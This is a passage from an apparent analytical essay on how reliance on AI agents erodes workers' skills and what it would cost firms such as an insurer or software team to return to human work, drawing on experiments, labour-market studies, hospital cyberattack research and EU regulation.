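*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the best-known experiment on programmers' skills, tested whether they learn less when AI helps them. The 52 participants had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every second while other parts of the program run. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

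The people who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's account of the trial, which its fellowship programme supported. The paper gives a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

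The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, so they had practised this skill more. More than half of all participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

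| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
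| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. The lower-scoring half of the AI users therefore accounted for the whole difference between the experiment's two main groups.

That doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects people. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions and also done better on the quiz. The top row also represents only two people. Researchers would have to assign the method of use at random to find out whether it makes the difference.

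In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to treating the trial as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. The trial can't show that anyone lost a skill, because none of the participants knew the Trio library beforehand. It measured what they failed to learn in half an hour, and a quiz a few minutes later is weak evidence of what either group would remember after a month of using Trio at work.

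Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant did. Some participants spent several minutes writing a single question, which made them think about the problem, and an agent requires less of that effort. Their prediction is plausible, but they did not test it.

The researchers also had trouble finding programmers who would work without AI. In a first pilot study, 35% of the people in the no-AI group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. The participants were paid online and didn't risk losing a job as employees would, but a firm that tells its programmers to go back to coding by hand may also find that some secretly keep using AI.

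### Fractions and logic puzzles

Larger experiments have used simpler tasks than programming. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 12 fraction problems and let about half the people use an AI assistant. They then removed the assistant without warning and had everyone try three more problems alone. People who had lost the AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for the others.

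In this first experiment, the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. A second experiment with 585 people tested everyone without AI at the start and based the exclusions on that. In this more reliable experiment, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

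As with the programmers, the people who did worst had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by the comparison group, which never had the AI. The few people who had access to the AI but chose not to use it solved 89%. Avoiding AI can't explain that score, since the comparison group didn't use it either. The people who avoided it were probably better at fractions or more determined, so comparing groups that people chose for themselves can be misleading.

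Liu and colleagues are most worried about persistence, because people who give up quickly don't learn. But they let participants skip problems, paid them the same amount however many they solved, and told them there was no penalty for wrong answers. These participants had less reason to keep trying than a programmer who has to fix a company website that has gone down.

Another study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), found that work done with AI is a poor guide to what a person can do alone. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Some of that gap may have existed from the start, since weaker solvers have more reason to ask. Managers at the Finnish accounting firm mistakenly judged their accountants by reports that software had largely produced.

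The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a positive result from an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on later tests taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when the researchers took it away.

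These experiments suggest that AI help doesn't always damage learning. The damage seems to come from handing over the whole task, which is how programmers use an agent.

### When programmers lost ChatGPT

In 2023 Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks, which let researchers see how programmers coped when they suddenly lost access to it. Two teams used public GitHub records and reached different conclusions.

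Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the four days before Italy's ChatGPT ban with the four days after it began. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' output, although users closed fewer issues (bug reports and feature requests). Less experienced users did slightly better without ChatGPT.

In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. Compared with users in France and Portugal, Italians produced 6.4% less during the ban and, by the researchers' measure, were 8.4% less likely to take up new programming languages. After ChatGPT returned, they reviewed and discussed other people's work 9.6% more.

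The longer study is probably the better guide to output, because programmers can spend four days finishing work they have already started. The 6.4% fall it found is an average that includes people who never used ChatGPT. If, for example, a quarter of the Italian programmers had been using it, those users' output would have fallen by about 26%.

Bonabi and colleagues count the use of a new programming language as a new skill, which can overstate what people learned. ChatGPT can write code in a language its user doesn't know, and some participants in the Trio experiment completed both tasks while learning little about the library. The drop during the ban may partly reflect people no longer publishing code they could not have written themselves.

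Neither study provides much evidence about skill erosion. ChatGPT had been available for only about four months when the ban began, so few people had had time to lose their skills. Its users still put their programs together themselves, and other tools that completed short pieces of code remained legal. The ban showed the effect of losing a useful tool, which was a mild drop of a few per cent.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy chatbot users in South Korea to work without chatbots for four days and keep a diary. Six were students, and only one was a professional developer. Participants found that tasks took longer than they expected, accepted lower standards in their writing, and disliked bothering other people with questions. Some found that people helped them more than the chatbot had. Several felt that they understood their work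 better and that it was more their own.

The 26-year-old developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without understanding the code around it. A biology and engineering student said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study therefore probably missed the people and the weeks for which losing AI would have been hardest.

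Participants also put work off until the four days were over, which makes a short trial look easier than a real return to working without AI, when they couldn't wait for it to come back. They were also chosen because they relied heavily on chatbots. A team that has let agents write its code for a year would start from a different position, and we can't infer from the Italian ban or the diary study how it would cope.

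### Fewer jobs for beginners

Agents can now do the simple coding tasks on which junior programmers used to learn, so companies have less reason to hire beginners. The most detailed evidence on whether hiring has fallen comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, and software development and customer service are among the more exposed. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%.

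Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers were hiring fewer young workers rather than dismissing more of them, since the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where they mostly use it to support their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful not to say that AI caused the shortfall, and they tested several other explanations. In one version of the analysis, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth:

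| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All of these together | 8.0 |

Adjusting for rising interest rates, a popular explanation for the weak market in technology jobs, barely changes the gap. Adjusting for education halves it, and after all the adjustments together, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI would also be expected to reduce demand for them, because it is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. If AI is the cause, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the adjustment is supposed to isolate.

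Another explanation for the gap is that technology companies have been correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic. This can't account for all of it, because the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022 the exposed occupations had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, and they have fallen further since. But a result that excludes programmers can't show why companies are hiring fewer of them. ADP Research, part of the company that supplied the payroll data, found that the United States already employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. Agents could do little programming then, so something else must have started the decline.

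The shortfall may also be smaller elsewhere. The gap is wider in these payroll records than in national surveys. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports effects below 1% in Denmark. Its American figure, a 13% fall for ages 22 to 25, matches the Stanford team's first estimate, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

Even if AI caused the entire 19% shortfall, about four-fifths of the expected young workers are still in these jobs. At that rate, the supply of experienced people would shrink but not disappear. How much the remaining beginners learn may matter more, and the Trio experiment suggests that this depends on whether they write code or only ask AI for it.

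A firm that went back to human programmers would also need people to organize them, and a manager who has spent years directing agents may never have had to split a project among 40 people. In *Skill Deprioritization*, Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) examined job advertisements from 1,820 listed American companies for about a year on either side of ChatGPT's release. Compared with less exposed companies, those whose work was more exposed to AI reduced demand for task-division skills by 23% and for coordination skills by 21.3%. Demand for people who can assign staff to tasks or settle conflicts did not change significantly. The study covers all kinds of jobs, and advertisements so soon after the release reflect what companies expected of AI more than its actual effects.

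### Code that nobody on the team has read

Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024. At 45 times that rate, the engineer would now be responsible for 4,500 lines a day. Reading carefully at 300 lines an hour, the engineer would need 15 hours to read what the agents produce in one day. The 100 lines a day and 300 lines an hour are invented, but the engineer can't read everything closely with any realistic figures.

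The team therefore relies on other checks. Programmers or their agents write tests that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude examines every proposed change before it can join the company's code, The Next Web reports. An engineer might read a summary, see that the tests passed and approve the change, so even if the code is excellent, no one on the team knows how it works.

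Programmers have always depended on code they haven't read, including libraries like Trio and old systems whose authors have left. But someone once understood that code, and often still does. Agent-written code may never have been understood by anyone, so a firm may have no one to hire for that knowledge, whereas General Motors could hire its supplier's staff.

MacIver (2026), an experienced developer, describes how Claude greatly improved the way one of his programs displays test results. Claude used a feature of the programming language Rust that he is bad at, and he says he "probably couldn't have written this code". But he and his colleagues had already decided what the code should do and roughly how. They could tell whether it worked, which is enough for most purposes until it breaks in a way that Claude can't fix.

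Tests can measure how well individuals understand such code. The four programmers in the Trio experiment who let the AI write everything scored 39% on a quiz minutes after handing in their work. However, the quiz covered the library in general rather than the programs they had submitted, and four people are too few to generalize from. A more useful test would be for a firm to pick 20 changes that agents made last month, ask the responsible engineers to predict without AI what each piece of code will do with an unusual input, and compare their answers with what happens. The firm could also plant a fault in a copy of the program and time how long the team takes to find it.

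Unread code would cause far less trouble if the team went back to writing code itself but kept AI as an adviser. A program contains complete instructions for what it does, unlike a log of an agent's decisions, so the AI could explain any part of it. Without AI, the team would have to read all the code itself, and one year at 45 times the old pace leaves as much code as 45 years at the old pace, minus whatever the agents have replaced or deleted.

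### When the advice is the code

In software, an advisory AI's answer can be the finished work, unlike at the motor insurer, where estimating fraud and paying the garage are separate steps. A programmer asks how to sort customers by their last purchase, the AI replies with code that does it, and the programmer pastes it in and runs it. Under the definitions used here, the AI has only advised and the programmer has carried out the task.

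The programmer may do very little in this arrangement. The AI in the Trio experiment was advisory in this sense, and the people who pasted in its code learned little. A software firm that replaced its agents with an advisory AI could announce that people were doing the work again, while its programmers wrote little more code themselves than before.

Reviewing code also takes different skills from writing it. A reviewer has to notice what is missing but doesn't need to remember every detail of a language's grammar. MacIver checks a capable colleague's code for misunderstandings and weak design. When the code comes from an AI or a junior programmer, he also has to watch for shortcuts that defeat the purpose of the whole feature.

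Requiring a person to run the code provides some safety, because nothing happens until they do, but a person who can't judge the code only adds a delay. Once started, a program can also act many times without further approval. The insurer could ask an advisory AI for a program that reads claims and pays garages. Once a handler started it, it would settle 1,200 claims a day. Such a program comes close to the agentic systems that LawZero's safety case excludes.

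An ordinary program is easier to control than an agent because it follows fixed instructions, and people can read and test it before they use it. But the Finnish accounting firm's software was an ordinary program, and the accountants who relied on it still became less able to do the work themselves.

If people went back to reading all the code but AI still wrote it, firms would keep much of the productivity. At the same invented reading speed, an engineer who reviewed code for five hours a day could approve 1,500 lines. That is a third of what the agents produced, but 15 times the 100 lines the engineer wrote by hand in 2024. Lines are a crude measure, but with a difference this large, most firms would surely choose reviewing over writing by hand.

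Teams that hand coding to agents need people who can review code well. Today's senior programmers learned by writing code and fixing their own mistakes, and people who start their careers as reviewers may never get that practice. In the Trio experiment, the AI users fell furthest behind in debugging.

Writing some code by hand might prevent this, and it added little time in the experiment. People who asked the AI only about concepts and wrote their own code took 22 minutes, two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI write everything, and scored 65% instead of 39%. But the assistant was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and an agent might now finish both tasks in a minute or two while the programmer does something else. As agents improve, a firm gives up more working time whenever it asks someone to write the code.

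Software teams do have one advantage over the insurer, because the programs their agents wrote keep running if the company switches the agents off. The insurer's claims would start to pile up the same afternoon, but a software company's customers may notice nothing for weeks. The team could use that time to read the most important code and relearn what it needs, unless somebody finds a security flaw first.

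## What a return would cost a firm, and what it costs to stay able to return

A rough formula for the restoration cost, the one-off part of what a firm pays to return to human work, is

R = H(c + w·τ·s) + D + E

H is the number of people the firm has to hire, c is the cost of hiring each one, and w is the monthly wage. τ (tau) is the number of months a recruit needs to become fully proficient, and s is the average shortfall in output over that time. For a recruit who starts at zero and improves steadily, s is 0.5. D is the cost of rebuilding procedures and tools, and E is the cost of errors and backlog.

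Suppose a large insurer has cut its claims team from 200 people to 40 and wants to go back to 200 (all figures here are invented). It must hire 160 people at a hiring cost of $8,000 each. Recruits earn $6,000 a month and take nine months to become proficient, with an average shortfall of 0.5 over that time, so the shortfall costs $27,000 per recruit. Adding the hiring cost brings this to $35,000 per recruit, or $5.6 million for all 160. Rebuilding procedures costs another $1 million, and errors and backlog cost $2 million, so R is $8.6 million.

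The wages of those 160 people come to $11.5 million a year, so over five years the insurer would pay them almost seven times the $8.6 million restoration cost. Lost skills and procedures account for much of the restoration cost but for none of the wages. Even if all 160 former handlers came back with their skills and tools intact, the insurer would pay about $1.3 million to hire them and $11.5 million a year to keep them. It would save the agents' fees, but those are probably well below $11.5 million, since otherwise it would have had little reason to cut the staff. A firm may therefore refuse to return to human staff because of the wages, even if it has lost none of the skills or procedures it would need.

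The insurer spends the $27,000 on overtime or temporary staff to get the missing work done, not on extra pay for the recruit. If it lets the claims wait instead, the cost belongs in E.

### Measured figures for the learning period

Each extra month of τ adds $480,000, and three earlier cases give some idea of how long the period might be. The new support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study started at about 72% of the speed they reached eight to ten months later, so their average shortfall was roughly 14%. For a two-year stop and a loss of 5% a month, the shipyard formula implies a shortfall of about 23% over the first year. The Finnish accountants were still improving 18 to 30 months after they lost their software, but nobody measured their shortfall, so the table uses the invented 0.5 for them.

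| Basis | τ in months | s | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| New support workers | 9 | 0.14 | $5.5 million |
| Shipyard formula | 12 | 0.23 | $6.9 million |
| Invented example | 9 | 0.5 | $8.6 million |
| Accounting firm, shorter period | 18 | 0.5 | $12.9 million |
| Accounting firm, longer period | 30 | 0.5 | $18.7 million |

The figures in the last two rows are probably too high, because the accountants could do some of the work from the start. Even the highest is less than two years' wages for the 160.

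Errors could change the result of this comparison. In their first nine months, the recruits might settle about 300,000 claims. If they overpaid 2% of those claims by $1,000 each, the insurer would lose $6 million, three times the amount in the example. The earlier cases provide no usable figure for such errors, so E is the least certain part of the formula.

### Training people with advisory AI

An advisory AI could explain policies to recruits, draft their letters and point out missing documents. If it shortened the learning period from nine months to five, R would fall by $1.9 million, to $6.7 million. It could save more by making all handlers faster. If they settled 15% more claims with its advice, the average gain Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in customer support, the insurer would need 174 handlers, saving another $1.9 million in wages every year.

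Recruits may perform well only while they have the advice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students solved more problems with an unrestricted AI tutor but scored below their classmates once they lost it. In another study the paper cites, learners asked for too much help even when they understood how this would harm them later. A recruit might therefore reach full output in five months and still be unable to settle a difficult claim alone after two years.

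Recruits who need an AI's advice to assess claims may be acceptable if the insurer objects only to AI that acts by itself. It then needs people who can work with the advice, and perhaps a second supplier in case the first fails. But these recruits offer little protection if the insurer doubts the AI's judgement. The insurer should therefore measure proficiency both with and without the advice, for instance by having recruits settle a batch of claims alone each month.

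Singh and colleagues list some ways to limit dependence on AI. Employers can require people to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI, or to commit to their own judgement before they see its answer. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. If such rules lengthened the insurer's training from five months to six, the insurer would still keep three-quarters of the $1.9 million.

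### Why a well-informed firm may let skill go

It is tempting to assume that firms lose skills because managers don't see it coming. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show that a manager who foresees the loss perfectly may still choose it. In their model, a worker's output is

p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here u is how intensively the worker uses AI, from 0 to 1, and S is skill, measured as what the worker could produce alone. AI adds α whoever uses it, and βS depends on the user's judgement. The term with γ makes each further step less valuable, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Skill changes at the rate

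dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

where S̄ is the worker's full potential and κ sets how quickly people learn and forget. Someone who uses AI for half the work drifts towards half their potential.

For example, one of their charts sets potential at 1, γ at 1, κ at 0.3 a year, the firm's discount rate at 10% a year, and β at 1, which means that AI helps experts and beginners equally. If α is also 1, the firm does best by setting u at 12.5%. Output immediately rises 11% above its old level. Skill then falls towards 87.5% of potential, and after about seven years output drops below where it started, eventually settling 1.6% lower. The firm still comes out ahead because it values seven years of higher output now more than a small permanent loss later, so warning it about skill erosion would not change its choice.

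Managers who expect to leave soon set AI use even higher. In another of Caosun and Aral's examples, a worker planning a ten-year career would set AI use at 14% and keep 86% of their potential skill. A manager with a three-year horizon would set it at 26%, which leaves the worker with 75%.

If the firm stops using AI, half the lost skill comes back in about 2.3 years, given the assumed value of κ. At that rate, a handler who returned at 75% of full skill would lose about ten months' output in total, worth $60,000 at the insurer's wages, more than twice the $27,000 for a beginner in the invented example. This recovery rate seems too slow for routine claims, since support workers learn most of their job within a year, but it may fit work that takes a decade to master.

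Other papers reach similar conclusions but add little independent support. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reproduces the results using the same equations, so it checks the arithmetic without testing the assumptions. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) uses a different model, in which AI help replaces a worker's effort one for one. In that model, more help always reduces skill in the long run, but productivity falls only if the lost skill outweighs the gain from AI. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model excludes AI that teaches its users, as the tool in the customer-support study apparently did. They also note that α tends to rise as AI improves. Once AI alone produces more than a fully skilled worker could, complete automation leaves output permanently higher, and the firm has no ordinary business reason to keep the skill.

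A firm may still want people in reserve in case its AI stops working. Caosun and Aral leave this out, but Singh and colleagues include it. In their model, a firm has AI that outperforms its workers but sometimes fails, and the firm decides how much work to give to people. Giving them work lowers output today and is worthwhile only because they may have to step in later.

The more reliable the AI, the less often the firm needs its workers to step in, and the less practice they get. With the settings behind one of the paper's charts, workers must stay involved in 57% of the work to keep their skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, but in 92% of it if the AI fails 5% of the time. The firm stops maintaining skill once it expects a future failure rate below about 10%. These percentages come from invented settings, but reliable agents would push a real firm in the same direction. The quality of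 the AI's work when it functions doesn't affect a single firm's decision, because workers' skill matters only when the AI fails.

### When staying prepared is worth the money

Preparing for a return is worthwhile if its yearly cost is less than the yearly chance of a return multiplied by what the preparation would then save.

Keeping all 160 handlers on the payroll fails this test, because the insurer would spend $11.5 million every year to avoid a one-off cost of $8.6 million. Suppose instead that the remaining 40 handlers spend a tenth of their time settling ordinary claims by hand, at a cost of $288,000 a year in wages. Keeping the software usable and the manuals current would add about $212,000, for a total of $500,000 a year. If this preparation cut the restoration cost by $3 million, it would pay for itself only if the insurer expected to need a return at least about once every six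 years, which few managers would think likely.

The result changes if the agents might have to stop overnight. If practised staff would then prevent a further $10 million in losses, the same spending is worthwhile even if the insurer expects only one such stop in 26 years. An orderly return carries much less risk because the agents can keep settling claims while people learn.

### Hospitals that lost their computers overnight

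Ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization out of its systems until the organization pays, has forced many hospitals to go back to paper without warning. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) measured what happened to their patients. Hospital volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%.

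These figures cover the effects of the whole attack, not just those of unfamiliar paperwork. Doctors also lost old scans, test results and monitoring equipment, which practice with paper could not replace.

Hillel Yaffe Medical Center in Israel lost every computer system in October 2021. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) compares the following eight weeks with the same period in 2019. Operations fell from about 243 a week to 143, and the share of beds in use fell from 83% to 64%. Births, heart catheterizations and outpatient visits did not change significantly, although outpatient visits were about 13% lower.

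Staff improvised by labelling blood samples by hand, telephoning the results and photographing scans with their phones, and within two or three days they had a full set of document templates. Senior doctors decided which tests and admissions could wait. Much of the drop in operations came from managers postponing non-urgent ones until they knew the equipment was safe. Activity then recovered as the record, laboratory and imaging systems came back. The missing computers therefore seem to have limited the hospital more than its staff's lack of practice did.

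Lack of practice shows more clearly among younger staff. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies, including one by Zhao and colleagues in which junior doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems struggled with paper. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* reports that senior surgeons had to put extra effort into teaching these doctors. Zhao and colleagues found no difference in deaths or length of stay between years with and without an attack. But yearly averages can hide worse outcomes in the month of an attack, and Straw and colleagues point out that hospitals often record mistakes in the system that the attack has disabled.

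Paper can also work well. Eberlein, Manaridou and colleagues (2026), in *Prescription Errors in a German Psychiatry Institution following a Cyber Attack*, checked prescriptions for 250 inpatients after an attack in July 2025. They found two minor copying errors over two weekends on paper and none in the following month. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, found 26 medication errors among 47 critical-care patients in London when an unplanned outage forced staff onto paper. Critical care involves more drugs and faster changes, and the two teams may have counted errors differently. The contrast suggests that an unrehearsed switch to paper can cause far fewer errors in a simple task than in a complicated one.

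A written plan also has to reach the people on duty. In *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity*, clinicians recalled chaotic switches to paper prescribing at night, with little leadership and no defined protocol.

The hospital staff lost their tools but still knew the work, because they had never stopped treating patients. Claims handlers at an insurer that had relied on agents for years would have to relearn both the tools and the work, so a three-week recovery is closer to a best case for them. However, most motor claims can wait a few days without anyone coming to harm.

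### If every firm returned at once

Nearby hospitals must also have taken most of the patients whom attacked hospitals turned away, because McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier version of the ransomware study, found almost no fall in the number of patients treated across a local area. Deaths at the neighbouring hospitals did not rise overall. But the extra load can still do harm. Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near an attacked one, where the share of cardiac-arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%.

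If a law halted AI agents everywhere, no unaffected firm could take over the work, and firms would compete for the same recruits. Suppose 50 insurers had each cut their claims teams from 200 to 40. The industry would have 2,000 experienced handlers and need 8,000 more. If each experienced handler could train two beginners at a time for nine months, they would train 4,000 in the first round and need 18 months to train all 8,000. A single insurer could avoid the wait by hiring handlers from the others, as General Motors hired from its suppliers, but all 50 could not do this at once.

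Hiring costs and wages would rise too. If hiring cost $16,000 per person, wages rose by 20% and proficiency took 18 months, each insurer's restoration cost would be about $15.9 million instead of $8.6 million. The wage increase would apply to all 200 handlers, adding $2.9 million a year to the wage bill.

No single firm has much reason to prevent this loss of skills. Caosun and Aral note that when many firms let the same skill fade, the economy loses expertise and teachers that none of them had an incentive to preserve. In one version of the model by Singh and colleagues, one of two identical firms invests in skills while the other draws on the shared pool of workers. The second firm's choice makes sense as long as someone else keeps replenishing the pool. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a model by Falk and Tsoukalas in which competition leads firms to adopt more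 AI than is good for the economy as a whole.

Under a general halt, however, insurers could pass on more of the cost to customers, because all of them would have similar costs. An insurer that returned alone would pay $11.5 million a year that its competitors did not, and it might lose customers if it raised its prices. A halt that allowed a year or two for training would also ease the shortage, provided the danger was not too urgent for that delay.

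### Ways to keep people in practice

The cheapest way to keep people in practice is to reserve some ordinary work for them. If each handler can settle 20 claims a day, the 40 remaining handlers could settle 80 of the insurer's 4,000 daily claims in a tenth of their time. The insurer should pick those claims at random, because handlers who see only what the agents reject get no practice at the routine claims that would be most of their work after a return. Random selection also lets the insurer compare its people and its agents fairly.

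*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that the software that assigns tasks could keep experienced people in practice by occasionally giving them work that an agent would otherwise do. It also proposes asking experts to explain their judgements or list what might go wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether this preserves skill, and a manager under pressure could easily switch it off.

The Finnish accounting firm depended on one expert, and that arrangement failed when the expert left. Rotating people through the work protects a firm from this, but it also spreads the same hours of practice more thinly. If the 80 claims went to 40 people, each would settle two a day. If they went to 160 employees from other departments, each would settle one every two days, which might keep the procedure familiar but would hardly build speed.

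Giving work to trainees costs more because they are slow and need supervision, but it is the only one of these methods that produces new experts. Firms may do too little of this training, since a trained handler can take the skill to a competitor. Singh and colleagues find that this risk discourages investment in training when workers give little thought to what a job will teach them. When workers care a great deal about learning, a firm that offers real practice can attract better people, which may offset part of the cost.

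Drills reveal problems that daily practice misses, such as an expired software licence or a step missing from the manual. Few organizations hold them often. *Ausfall kritischer Infrastrukturen in deutschen Krankenhäusern* (Geiger, Neuner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 72 German hospitals and found that 67% had held a general exercise for their crisis team at most once in five years. About 53% rehearsed power failures at least once a year. The survey did not cover working on paper, and it included too many large hospitals, which rehearse more often than small ones. The insurer's drills should run long enough to reach the end of an accounting period, because some omissions appear only when somebody reconciles the figures.

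Managers also need a reason to spend money on these measures. Caosun and Aral suggest testing workers regularly without AI and tying part of a manager's bonus to how their staff's skills develop over several years. That addresses the three-year horizon directly, although a firm would have to keep the tests from becoming a formality.

All these methods make a return faster and reduce errors, but they barely reduce the number of people the insurer has to hire. To reduce that number, the insurer could pay its former handlers to come back for two weeks a year, as an army does with reservists. At about $3,000 each, 160 people would cost $480,000 a year. The arrangement is untested, and some handlers would drop out as they found better jobs, but it would keep a pool of people the insurer could call back, as well as maintaining their skills.

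### What European law requires

Two European Union laws come close to requiring firms to prepare for a return. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025 to banks, most insurers and many other financial firms. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

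This could be a strong incentive for an insurer to keep its procedures in order if a supplier runs its claims agents. But the law lets a firm either bring the service in-house or move it to another supplier, so the insurer could plan to replace one company's agents with another's. That plan would not help if all agents had to stop. The exit rules also don't cover agents that the insurer builds and runs itself, although its general duty to plan for technology failures does cover them.

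The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An organization using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and insurance pricing.

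In insurance, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a system that only settles motor claims would probably fall outside it. Even where the duty applies, a firm could satisfy it with a few competent supervisors who know how to stop the agents.

A stricter rule might require an insurer to show each year that its own staff can settle a set number of claims without AI agents, but somebody would have to check that it did. German standards require monthly test runs of emergency generators, yet 15 of the 72 hospitals that Geiger and colleagues surveyed reported doing them only once in five years or never.
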